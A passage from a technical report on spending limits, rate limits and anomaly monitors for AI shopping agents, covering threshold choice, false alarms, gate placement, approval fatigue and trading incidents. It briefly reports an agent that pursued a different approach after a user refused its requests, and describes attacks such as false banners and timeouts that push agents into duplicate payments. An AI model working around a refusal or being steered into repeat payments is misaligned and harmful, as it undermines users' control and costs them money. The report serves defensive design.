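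The published rates imply that the DeepSeek version also flagged about 3% of the normal clinic runs and 7% of the normal purchasing runs in the test. At a rate of 7%, an agent that makes four purchases a day would trigger a false alarm every three or four days.

In a test at a technology company on an agent that looked for security flaws in software, the filter caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers had tampered with the sequence of steps. In one case, an attack made the agent write its report before running the check that should have come first. The agent still took the same five steps, so a count of its actions would have looked normal.

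The sequence of an agent's actions could be just as informative for payments. Operator's egg order was a single purchase of ordinary size, but the agent skipped asking the user. If a confirmation had come before every earlier purchase, a filter of this kind could have flagged the order. It could also distinguish an agent that looks up its order after a timeout from one that immediately pays again.

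Liu and colleagues present their method as a way to examine runs after they finish, when any payment would already have gone through. To block payments with it, the harness would have to check the steps so far before each payment. For an agent that operates a screen, the harness would also have to label the clicks.

A duplicate purchase can also follow the normal sequence of steps. If a false banner sends the agent through a complete second checkout, including the user's confirmation, the steps will look the same as those of a purchase the user wanted.

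## Choosing a threshold

Every limit and filter described so far acts at some threshold, such as three purchases a minute, $100 a day or three standard deviations. A stricter threshold causes more false blocks, in which the gate stops a legitimate action, but fewer missed harms, in which the gate lets a harmful action through. The right balance depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Weighing the two mistakes

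Suppose there is a probability *p* that the user doesn't want an order. If the gate lets the order through, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, where *L* is the loss from an unwanted order. If the gate stops it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *C* is the cost of a false block. The gate should therefore stop the order when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as saying that *p* is greater than *C* / (*L* + *C*).

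The table applies this rule to three orders, using costs made up for illustration. A false block usually costs the user $5 worth of time, but one that delays urgent medicine costs $2,000.

| Order | Loss if unwanted | Cost of a false block | Stop if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 headphones | $40 | $5 | 11.1% |
| $4,000 computer | $4,000 | $5 | 0.12% |
| $40 of urgent medicine | $40 | $2,000 | 98.0% |

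No single threshold suits all three orders. The gate should stop the computer order if there is more than about a 1 in 800 chance that the user doesn't want it, but let the medicine order through unless it is almost certainly a mistake.

The loss can be less than the full price. If the user can return the second pair of headphones for $10 in postage and effort, the threshold for that order rises from 11.1% to 33.3%.

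Banks face a similar choice with fraud. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020), Höppner, Baesens and colleagues derive a slightly different rule, because a bank that stops a payment has to contact the customer whether or not the payment is fraudulent. The bank should stop a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds the cost of intervening divided by the amount of the payment. In their example, a €1,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and intervening costs €10. Letting the payment through costs €100 on average, so the bank should stop it even though it is probably legitimate. Under this rule, a payment smaller than the cost of intervening is never worth stopping.

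With the costs in the table, a gate that wrongly stops one urgent medicine order has to prevent 50 unwanted $40 orders to break even. *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in public-safety work, proves more generally that a policy of caution increases total harm if it prevents less harm than it causes by refusing actions that people needed.

### Where the probability comes from

The rule only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the orders the gate gives a 10% chance of being unwanted are in fact unwanted. An operator can use past cases to convert a purchase count or a z-score into a probability. If 20 of 200 earlier orders with similar scores were unwanted, the probability is about 10%.

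An operator with enough past cases can also skip the conversion. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content moderation system that either accepts a model's decision or sends it to a human reviewer. Its threshold is the one that minimises the combined cost of missed errors and reviews on a separate set of labelled examples. To do this for payments, an operator would need many confirmed unwanted orders, which may take a long time to collect.

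Changing a threshold may have no effect if many actions share the same score. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate for tool-calling agents that approves a plan if its score is at least 0.80. The 979 approved plans had only four scores: 0.81, 0.855, 0.99 and 1. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 would reject none of them, while raising it to 0.82 would reject 105, or 10.7%. An operator should look at how the scores are distributed before changing a threshold.

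An agent could also estimate the probability and decide for itself when to ask a person, but current models do this inconsistently. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether hotel guests cancelled their bookings and whether a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini handed over half its decisions when its predictions were about 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano did so when its predictions were 91% accurate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

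In a test by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, telling a model the penalties for answering wrongly and for escalating to a person improved its decisions only slightly. A wrong answer carried four times the penalty of escalating, so the model should have escalated whenever its accuracy was below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time without this information and 63.9% with it. Adding extended reasoning raised the rate to 78.8%. Training the model on worked calculations raised it to almost 100%, but only when the prompt stated how accurate the model's predictions were. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, and the rate fell to about 84%. The test didn't cover payments, but the results are a good reason to compare accuracy with the threshold in the harness, where it takes one line of ordinary code.

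### A limit on the number of purchases

For a limit on purchases, the operator can estimate how often legitimate activity would exceed it. Suppose an agent makes an average of 0.2 legitimate purchases per ten minutes, or 1.2 an hour. If purchases are independent and equally likely at any time, the number in each period follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* purchases is

P(*k*) = e^(−0.2) × 0.2^*k* / *k*!

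This gives no purchases in 81.87% of periods, one in 16.37%, and two or more in 1.75%. Three or more occur in 0.11%.

A limit of one purchase per ten minutes may therefore seem harmless, since legitimate activity exceeds it in only 1.75% of periods. But most periods contain no purchases at all, so the share of purchases that the gate blocks is much higher:

| Limit per ten minutes | Periods over the limit | Purchases blocked with a fixed window | Purchases blocked with a sliding window |
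|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75% | 9.4% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

The sliding window blocks more because it also catches purchases on either side of a boundary between periods. With either window, a limit of two causes far fewer false blocks but lets a duplicate through whenever the user wanted only one pair of headphones.

Real purchases cluster, so the true rates are probably worse. A user who asks for gifts for twelve relatives creates twelve orders in a short time, then perhaps none for a week. Demand also varies with the calendar. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, using central bank data. About 17% of the week's payments fall on a Friday and 8% on a Sunday, and the simulator adds a spike on payday.

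Clustering can make high purchase counts much more common. Suppose the same agent is idle in nine periods out of ten and averages two purchases in the tenth. The overall average is still 0.2, but two or more purchases now occur in 5.9% of periods and three or more in 3.2%, which is 28 times the Poisson figure. If the agent works around the clock, its legitimate purchases would exceed a limit of two almost five times a day, whereas the Poisson formula predicts about once every six days.

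### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 shopping sessions contain an unwanted repeat. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

- It flags 90 of the 100 sessions with an unwanted repeat.
- It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate sessions.

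Of the 1,089 alarms, only 90 are right, or about 8%.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the costs. If the gate blocks every flagged order, and each unwanted order costs $40 and each false block costs $5, the filter saves $3,600 but causes $4,995 in false blocks, so users would be better off without it. The filter breaks even when an unwanted order costs about $55.50. If each one cost $4,000, it would save $360,000 for the same $4,995 in false blocks. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would also help, because about 47% of alarms would be right if the filter still caught 90 repeats.

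An operator needs to know how common unwanted repeats are in ordinary use before choosing a threshold. Benchmark results are a poor substitute because tests such as Li's LIMBO are designed to cause failures.

Payment fraud is even rarer than the repeats in this example. In *PixSim*, about one payment in 18,000 is fraudulent. With the main version of the fraud scorer, only 6.3% of the payments flagged for review came from fraud victims, but the system stopped more than half of the money at stake before it left the victims' accounts.

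### Several filters at once

An operator may run several checks together, such as a purchase quota, an amount cap, a throttle on new payees, a z-score test, a loop filter, a check on the order of steps and a limit on attempts. Suppose each flags 10% of legitimate sessions, independently of the others, and the gate acts on any alarm. Then 0.9⁷, or 47.8%, of legitimate sessions would pass all seven, and the gate would act on the other 52.2%.

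Real filters overlap, so a user who buys twelve gifts in an hour might exceed the quota, the cap and the z-score threshold at once. Overlap lowers the combined rate, but not below the 10% rate of each filter alone.

One remedy is to set a single review budget for all the filters together, which is the share of legitimate activity the operator accepts having flagged. With a budget of 1%, seven independent filters could each flag only about 0.14% of legitimate sessions. The operator could also require two filters to agree before the gate acts, which would reduce the share of legitimate sessions affected from 52.2% to 15.0%. But harms that only one filter can detect would then go through, and a duplicate payment to a familiar recipient might be one of them.

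### The cost of avoiding false alarms

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured how many failures a filter misses as its threshold rises. The researchers used records of agents at work to build a small map of which kinds of step follow which. A monitor then tracked each new run on the map and raised an alarm if the agent looped through the same kinds of step too often.

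The paper sets the thresholds at percentiles of the runs used to build the monitor and tests them on SWE-agent, a coding agent that tries to fix software bugs. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Alarms that were right | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 (30th percentile) | 85.2% | 86.4% | about 72% |
| 0.842 (50th percentile) | 65.3% | 90.5% | about 37% |
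| 0.917 (70th percentile) | 38.9% | 95.6% | about 10% |
| 0.957 (90th percentile) | 11.3% | 100% | 0% |

The setting with no false alarms missed almost nine in ten failures. It caught the rest 59% of the way through a run on average, by which point a shopping agent could easily have paid.

The high share of correct alarms at the lower thresholds is weak evidence that the monitor can detect failures, because 84.3% of the runs failed. An alarm on every run would have been right 84.3% of the time and caught every failure. If only one session in 1,000 failed, as in the shopping example, and the monitor otherwise performed as it did at the 70th percentile, only about 0.4% of its alarms would be right.

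Even the 0% in the last row is uncertain. The test included only about 63 successful runs, so the true false alarm rate could be almost 5%. At that rate, 99,900 legitimate shopping sessions would produce nearly 5,000 false alarms.

The thresholds also may not transfer to other kinds of work. On airline customer service, a version of the monitor with an extra rule did somewhat better than flagging every run, and 76.0% of its alarms were correct. On retail customer service, only 31.0% were correct, a slightly lower share than flagging every run would have produced. Cho and colleagues also found that failed coding runs looped about twice as often as successful ones, while on a set of web tasks the successful runs looped more. A loop threshold chosen for coding agents could therefore flag shopping agents that are doing well.

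### False blocks when reviewers are few

How well a threshold works also depends on how many people can review alarms. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated this for human payment fraud, such as scams and stolen accounts, but not for agents that repeat orders.

In the simulation, the system scores each payment, automatically blocks those with the highest scores, and holds others for a human analyst. If no analyst reviews a held payment within 30 minutes by day or an hour at night, the payment goes through. With six analysts, the system wrongly blocked an average of 404 legitimate payments in 20 days, out of about 24 million payments. The analysts made 361 of these false blocks and the automatic rule made 43.

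| Analysts and scorer | False blocks in 20 days | Fraud victims' money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Six analysts, main scorer | 404 | 12.1% |
| Three analysts, main scorer | 127 | 32.0% |
| Six analysts, noisy scorer | 1,954 | 57.4% |
| Six analysts, very noisy scorer | 422,800 | 54.9% |

With no intervention at all, victims lost about 78% of the money.

Halving the team reduced false blocks by more than two thirds, but only because 77% of the held payments went through without review. An operator who watched only false blocks might take this for an improvement, even though fraud losses almost tripled.

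The system wrongly blocked 422,800 payments because the researchers had added so much random error to the scores that many payments reached the maximum, which was also the threshold for automatic blocking. These were less than 2% of all payments, but blocking them caused about 24 million reais in harm. Together with the remaining fraud losses, the total was 7.8 times the amount the fraudsters were trying to take.

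The threshold can also rise as the queue of held payments grows. With three analysts, one such rule reduced the share of held payments that expired from 77% to 12%, but losses were about the same as with the fixed rule. With six analysts, victims lost 22.1% of their money under the adjustable rule, compared with 12.1% under the fixed rule.

To get these figures, Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate payments they review and that each false block costs 50 reais plus 2% of the payment. They had no public source for either assumption.

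### Setting the number by hand

The simplest method is for a person to choose the limit. This works on the first day, before there are any records, and the limit is easy to explain to users. The person can also plan for events the records don't show, such as a first Christmas. But a limit chosen without evidence can be badly wrong, and one that was right in spring may be too low in December. People may also be tempted to leave a default in place, even if it was meant for another kind of work.

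Past traffic can make the choice less arbitrary. *Find appropriate rate limit*, from the website-protection company Cloudflare, describes a tool that shows the request rates of the 50 busiest visitors. The operator moves a line up or down to see which of them a limit would affect, then checks the same limit against a period with a known attack or a peak in traffic. Cloudflare recommends only logging violations of a new rule at first, and switching to blocking once the results look right.

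The same steps would work for a purchase limit, but many operators won't have a past incident of repeated orders to check it against. And because the trial only logs orders without blocking them, any duplicates will go through.

### Using a percentile of past traffic

An operator can use a percentile to choose the threshold. In an example from Microsoft, the busiest visitor to a demonstration website made 459 requests in five minutes and the next busiest made 106, while most stayed well below 30. A limit based on the busiest visitor would be far too high for the others. Microsoft suggests finding each visitor's highest count and setting the limit near the 95th percentile of those counts.

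An operator who sets the limit at a percentile can estimate the number of false blocks in advance, but the limit blocks a fixed share of users even if nobody is doing anything wrong. At the 95th percentile of weekly maximums, about 50 of 1,000 legitimate customers would exceed the limit in a typical week. Past mistakes also count as normal activity, as they do in an anomaly filter's baseline.

Percentiles are also too coarse for purchases. In the Poisson example, the 95th percentile of the ten-minute counts is one purchase and the 99th is two. With a sliding window, raising the limit from one purchase to two reduces the share of blocked purchases from 16.7% to 1.6%, and there is no setting in between.

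Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* describes an automated version for business websites. The service counts each session's requests in ten-minute periods over the previous seven days and recommends a limit for each operation, such as logging in or resetting a password. It also shows the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. Cloudflare advises customers to use the overall recommendation instead of a single percentile, which may cause false alarms when there are many outliers.

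The recommendation changes with traffic, which saves work but lets a week of faulty behaviour raise the limit. Seven days is also too short to cover a monthly payday or a yearly holiday. The service may recommend nothing for an operation with too little traffic, and a single household's shopping agent would almost certainly have too little.

### Following each agent's habits

A threshold based on each agent's own baseline suits both light and heavy buyers. But as the z-score examples showed, it works badly for new agents and can rise as a fault increases an agent's spending.

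A limit specific to one agent also needs more data than a shared limit. To estimate the number of daily purchases that an agent exceeds on one day in 1,000, an operator would need at least 1,000 days of records, or almost three years. Pooling the records of 100 similar agents would provide 1,000 days of records in 10 days, but the limit would no longer be specific to one agent.

### Taking the number from the task

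The user's request often contains the best limit. A request for one pair of headphones allows one order, a request for gifts for twelve relatives allows up to twelve, and a request to pay eight coworkers allows one payment to each. A limit taken from the request can catch the first duplicate, which a general limit usually can't do without blocking legitimate purchases. A request-based limit also needs no past records and doesn't depend on how fast the agent works.

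Turning the user's request into a numerical limit is difficult. A model that reads the request can misread it, so the harness should show the user the limit before shopping begins. The harness should also fix the limit before the agent opens any web pages or messages, or the agent could raise it in response to a false banner. Later changes would need the user's approval, for example when a shop cancels an order and the agent has to buy the item elsewhere.

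For payments, this is probably the best method whenever the user gives a clear quantity. The consequences of a mistake still matter, so an operator might allow one extra order of urgent medicine but no extra $4,000 computer. A request such as "stock up on whatever we need" contains no quantity, so the operator has to use a limit set by hand, preferably with an amount cap. Percentiles of past traffic are more useful for page loads and searches, because these are frequent enough to provide good statistics and an occasional false block does little harm.

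## What happens when a limit is reached

When an order exceeds a threshold, the gate can refuse it, delay it or refer it to the user. The gate can also take away the agent's means of payment or shut the agent down. How well each response works depends partly on where the gate is.

### Where to put the gate

A limit can be a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "never place more than one order an hour", or a check in the harness, on the shop's website or at the card issuer. The check can also be in a tool gateway, separate software that holds the card details and sends all of the agent's payment requests.

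| Place | Information it can use | How an agent could pay without passing it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Everything the model reads, including the user's request | By misreading, ignoring or losing the instruction |
| Harness | The user's request and every action the model proposes | By running a script that sends its own payments |
| Tool gateway | The amount, the recipient and any idempotency key | By using a card saved with a shop |
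| Merchant | The cart and the customer's earlier orders | By ordering from another shop |
| Card issuer | The amount, the shop and the card's earlier payments | By using another card |

An instruction to the model is the weakest option, because nothing outside the model enforces it.

Suppose the agent presses "Place order" once for the $40 headphones. The shop accepts the order and the card issuer puts a hold on $40, but the confirmation page never loads, so the agent can't tell that the order went through. The harness has a record of the user's request for one pair and of one order with an unknown outcome. If it can also read the user's order emails or the card's pending payments, it has enough information to recognise a second press as a mistake.

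A gate also has to come after any software that can multiply an order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong at the stockbroker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight had checks in the systems that received customers' orders, but too few in its router, the software that split each order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. One of the router's eight servers was still running old code that no longer kept count of the shares it had traded. In response to 212 small customer orders, that server sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

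A check placed before the router would have counted only the 212 customer orders. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls at the last point before orders reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

### Five ways to handle the second order

Now the agent presses "Place order" again. If the second press would create a separate order, the user ends up with this many pairs of headphones:

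| Response to the second order | First order went through | First order got lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse it | 1 | 0 |
| Delay it, then send it | 2 | 1 |
| Ask the user, who approves | 2 | 1 |
| Ask the user, who says no | 1 | 0 |
| Withdraw the agent's right to pay | 1 | 0 |
| Stop the agent | 1 | 0 |

None of these results in one pair in both cases, because none checks what happened to the first order. A delay helps only if the harness uses it to look for the first order and drops the second if it finds the first. Even that can fail when the first order is very late, as Li's experiments with waiting showed.

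After a refusal, the user can still decide what to do, but the agent may look for another way to finish its task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give agents permissions, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. A shopping agent might buy the headphones from a second shop. To prevent this, the gate should refuse any further order for the same intent, whichever shop or button the agent uses, and notify the agent that the first order may have gone through.

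An operator can stop an agent from paying by freezing the card or revoking the agent's access to it. This blocks new payments at every shop where the agent uses that card, but it usually doesn't cancel a payment the issuer has already approved, such as a pending $40 charge. It also stops the agent from buying the user's groceries, unless the agent has a separate card for each errand.

Stopping the agent does not cancel its pending order. If the record of that order disappears with the agent, a new session may repeat the task and buy the same item again. The harness should save the record outside the agent and give the user a list of orders with unknown outcomes.

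Financial regulators also expect firms to deal with the unfinished transactions a stopped system leaves behind. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately and to have a plan for managing outstanding orders after a shutdown.

Someone also has to decide when to shut the system down. Knight Capital had no procedure for this, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which reactivated the faulty old code and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

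### A limit that doesn't reset itself

Article 15 of the EU regulation requires "repeated automated execution throttles", which count how many times a firm has applied a trading strategy. After a number of repeats that the firm chooses in advance, the system must switch itself off without waiting for anyone to decide, and stay off until a designated member of staff switches it on again.

An ordinary rate limit renews the agent's allowance as time passes. With a limit of two orders an hour, an agent stuck on the headphones page could buy 48 pairs in a day, for $1,920. If the harness instead disabled purchases after two orders until the user restarted them, the total would stay at $80 however long the user was away, but legitimate errands would also have to wait for the user to return.

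Article 15 also requires a firm to count every order toward its limits as soon as it sends the order. This has the same purpose as reserving money before a payment, since an order with no reply still uses up part of the allowance.

### How closely do people read warnings?

When an agent reaches a limit, asking the user seems natural because the user knows how many pairs of headphones they want, but they may not read the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

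The best figures come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To test attention directly, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

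Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, and they might read a request more carefully if it involved spending their own money. Even so, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask rarely.

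The scope of the question may also matter. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This higher rate suggests that people look more closely at a proposal for a whole task than at a single command, although plans may simply need more changes. A shopping agent could ask once, before it starts, whether the user wants one pair for up to $45.

The wording of the approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information, with some reports in both groups. The requests showed a command but not its effect on the files. A payment request that reads "Buy headphones for $40?" has the same weakness, because it matches what the user asked for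 but doesn't mention that they may already have paid. A more informative request would be "You may already have paid this shop $40 a minute ago. Buy a second pair?"

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Trained professionals also override warnings. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined a London subsidiary of Citigroup £27.8 million after a trader's mistake on 2 May 2022. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, about 7,700 times the intended amount.

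A Citigroup trader got a pop-up listing 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, and they cancelled $248 billion of orders. The rest were soft warnings. The trader overrode them all at once, then clicked "OK" on a final screen that gave the remaining total, about $196 billion. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest of the orders 14 minutes later, and the bank lost $48 million.

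The soft warnings stopped none of the orders. The hard blocks stopped more than half the basket by value but let the rest continue, because they applied to each order separately. The FCA found that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London business added one, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the incident. That limit is about 69 times the size of the intended trade, so it would rarely interfere with normal work but would have stopped this basket.

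A user can set a hard cap well above the price of any normal purchase. A $500 cap would stop an order for 100 pairs of headphones without blocking most errands. It wouldn't stop the agent from ordering a second pair, so preventing duplicates requires a limit based on the user's request.

Hard blocks sometimes stop orders that a firm wants to place. The EU regulation allows exceptions, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the exception and a designated person has to authorise it, so the trader can't override the block alone. A household has no risk department, so the closest equivalent is probably a separate screen, outside the agent's control, where the user can allow one extra order.

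Exceptions to a limit should also expire. In March 2020, Citigroup staff raised one price limit from 5% to 15% because markets were volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident. A user who raises a shopping limit for Christmas could also forget to lower it afterward.

When a control blocks an order, someone also needs to find out about it. After trading began, Citigroup's automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, but the staff on duty didn't escalate the alerts. A second monitoring team missed 226 suspensions for high message rates because its software had filtered them out. When a gate stops several purchases in a row, it should send the user one clear message and disable further purchases.

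Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, goes back to asking the user to approve actions after its automated check blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. This keeps the work moving, but according to Anthropic's own figures, users are much more likely than the automated check to approve something dangerous.

### When the block does the damage

Blocking a safe retry is the most avoidable harm a limit can cause. Suppose the limit is one order an hour and the network loses the first order for the headphones. A gate that counts attempts would block a retry with the same idempotency key, and the user would get nothing. The gate should therefore check the key, the amount and the recipient before it applies the limit. A separate, generous limit on retries would stop the agent from resending the same request all day.

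A limit can also stop an agent from correcting a mistake. Suppose an agent is allowed two purchase actions an hour, including cancellations, and it places the same order twice. It can't cancel the duplicate until the hour is up, and the shop may have sent the parcel by then. Trading firms face a similar risk. The EU rules require them to limit the messages they send to the market, counting cancellations as well as new orders, so a firm that sets the limit too low could block its own emergency cancellations.

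Cancellations and refunds should have their own limit. The gate should allow them only for orders that the agent placed, and refunds should go back to the original card. Without those conditions, an agent could mistakenly cancel orders the user placed, or an attacker could redirect a refund.

A limit can block an order after part of it has been bought. Suppose a user with a $200 cap asks for return flights at $150 each way. The first purchase goes through and the gate refuses the second, so the user has paid for a flight they may not be able to use. To avoid this, the gate can try to reserve the full $300 before the agent buys anything. It would then refuse the whole trip at the start, and the user could raise the cap or change the plan. If the second purchase still fails after the money is reserved, for example because the flight sells out, the agent should ask the user whether to keep or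 cancel the first ticket.

Delaying orders that exceed a limit can merely postpone the loss. With a limit of two orders an hour, an agent that presses the headphones button 76 times in an hour leaves 74 orders in the queue. If the gate releases them together, the user pays another $2,960. Releasing two an hour only spreads the same cost over 37 hours. The gate has to merge repeated orders for the same intended purchase and give each remaining order an expiry time. It should also check each order against the user's request again just before sending it.

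### When the counter is unavailable

A gate may be unable to read its count, for example because the database that stores it is offline. The gate fails open if it then lets actions through, and fails closed if it blocks them.

When a gate fails open, the user usually pays first, though the shop may bear part of the cost through returns. When it fails closed, the user goes without the purchase and the shop loses a sale. The operator chooses which way the gate fails but may bear little of either loss directly.

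Suppose the counter is unavailable for an hour, and the agent makes an average of 1.2 legitimate purchases an hour. At $5 per false block, failing closed costs the user about $6. Failing open costs nothing if the agent is working properly, but a stuck agent could spend $3,040. Failing closed is cheaper if the chance that the agent gets stuck during that hour is more than about 1 in 500. The agent may also get stuck at the same time as the counter fails, because a network failure that cuts off the counter can also cut off the shop's confirmations.

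Wrongly blocking an urgent medicine order could cost $2,000. An operator could keep a small emergency allowance for when the counter is down, such as one order of up to $50 across all of the user's agents, and add any such order to the count once the counter is working again.

Citigroup's warning about the total value of the basket failed open. Because market data was missing, the warning displayed "cannot be found" instead of a figure, and the trader could override it like the others. The missing data also affected a field that the trader used to check the basket. The software substituted a price of −1 for the missing index price, so 58 million units appeared as −58,000,000, which the trader took for the $58 million they expected. The software should have blocked the basket when a value was missing, or at least shown the value as missing.

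### Holding back when the outcome is unknown

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that waits when an outcome is unknown. The system is meant to stop attackers from running up an agent's bill for tokens, the small units of text that models process and providers charge for. Every call to a model or tool passes through a gateway, which also controls the access credentials.

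The gateway reserves tokens before each call, much as a payment gate can reserve money, and checks the result before passing it to the agent. If the gateway can't tell whether a call took effect, it keeps the reservation pending and holds later calls that could make matters worse. Before repeating an action, the system checks the business's own records. It may retry only if they show that the action didn't happen, so it never repeats an action whose outcome is still unclear.

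In the headphones example, this would prevent a second order while the first charge was pending. It could also leave the user without headphones if the first order was lost and the shop's records stayed unclear.

When part of a task exhausts its budget or falls into a loop, the system suspends normal work on it and may attempt a recovery. Recovery has its own token pool, 10% of the total token budget in the tests, with at most three attempts per run. The system never refills this pool, even after a successful recovery, because otherwise an attacker could cause repeated failures to get more tokens for the agent to waste.

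Chen and colleagues compared their system with an agent that had the same task plan but none of the controls. They used 127 simulated tasks, mostly in customer service for airlines, shops, telecom companies and banks. The table shows the results for the model Qwen3.8-Flash at the strongest setting of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task without the controls | Change in tokens with the controls | Change in task success |
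|---|---|---|---|
| Added text that stays in the agent's working memory | 274,700 | −22.5% | −14 percentage points |
| One very long tool result | 912,800 | −76.9% | −3 percentage points |
| Repeated false timeouts | 218,300 | −5.1% | +5 percentage points |

The controls saved the most when a single result was very large. They saved very little when the agent received false timeouts, the attack most like a hanging checkout page. Without an attack, the controls had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. Qwen completed 76% with or without them, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 86% with them and 83% without.

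Across all strengths of the three attacks, Qwen completed between 55% and 64% of tasks with recovery and between 21% and 31% without it. A gate that ends tasks at the first sign of trouble may therefore end many that the agent could have completed.

These results are about tokens, and the recovery pool doesn't translate directly into money. Ten percent of a $100 budget is $10, which isn't enough to buy a replacement pair of headphones. A fixed number of retries that only the user can restore would be closer to the original idea.

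The tests also don't show whether the system prevents duplicate charges, because Chen and colleagues created the false timeouts by intercepting calls before they reached the tool. The original action never happened, so a retry couldn't duplicate it. The system needs trusted access to order records or transaction statuses. A harness that shops on an ordinary website may have only an order page, which can be out of date.

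## How limits and filters are tested, and what they miss

A test of a limit or filter has to measure both the harm it prevents and the trouble it causes. The usual measure is the share of harmful sessions a filter catches, but any filter can catch more by flagging more. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) adjusted one set of payment detectors to several review budgets, each defined as the share of legitimate traffic that could be flagged. The detectors caught 26% of attacks with a 1% budget, 44% with 5% or 10%, and 69% with 20%. A fair comparison of two filters therefore has to give both the same budget.

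A filter can also catch a problem too late. The z-score filter described earlier would flag a stuck agent at its eleventh order, after $400 had gone through. A test that only counts flagged sessions would record this as a success, so tests should also report the number and total value of the payments that went through before the filter stopped the agent.

Another measure is how many legitimate tasks the agent completes. The number of blocked actions may not reflect this, because some actions matter more to a task than others. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), every attacked run with a recorded block still completed its legitimate task, which didn't need the blocked action. But when two legitimate uploads were blocked, the task failed both times because it required a receipt for the upload.

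Gates also add delay. In the APEX test, Uddin and colleagues measured an average of 86.9 milliseconds per request with the spending policy and 8.0 without it. The difference is small compared with the roughly eight seconds a fast screen agent spends on each step. Users are more likely to notice an order that waits hours for approval. Refusals are often quicker than completed payments, so a gate that refuses many requests can appear fast on average. Measuring delay only for successful purchases avoids this problem.

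To compare a quota with an amount cap fairly, Zheng and colleagues first set each limit to the lowest value that allowed every normal payment plan, then compared the worst-case losses. Without this step, the stricter limit would look safer just because it blocked more. They also note that a correctly set up ordinary shared counter does as well as their own system.

### Does the counter work, and does it recognise harm?

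A conformance test checks that a control follows its own rules. In Aravind's test, for example, a gate with a limit of 30 calls refused calls 31 to 35. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) gives a general form, in which each test specifies the agent, the action, the expected decision and the expected log entry. Mastercard's similar checklist for merchants that sell to agents includes confirming that their systems reject purchases outside the user's instructions and return the right error codes.

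A purchase limit would be worth testing with two simultaneous orders, orders on either side of a window boundary, a restart of the harness, and a retry with the same idempotency key. Each test has one correct result, so a failure indicates a bug. Aravind added a rule during a session and found that the gate applied it without a restart. This would matter to a user who lowers a limit while the agent is shopping.

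A gate can pass every conformance test even if its limit is far too high for purchases. To test whether a filter recognises harm, someone has to label actions as harmful or legitimate without using the filter's own rule. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* tests a policy on 22 labelled actions. The policy blocked all 6 prohibited actions, none of the 14 legitimate ones, and neither of the 2 included to show known gaps. The researchers chose the 14 legitimate actions themselves, so the result doesn't measure how often the policy would wrongly block actions in ordinary use. Even if the 14 had been sampled at random, a gate that wrongly blocks 19% of legitimate actions would have about a 5% chance of blocking none of them.

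### Why old logs can't show how an agent reacts

An easy way to test a limit or filter is to replay old logs through it and see which actions it would have stopped. This works well for counting false alarms on normal traffic, but it can't show what an agent does after being blocked, because the agent in the log never was.

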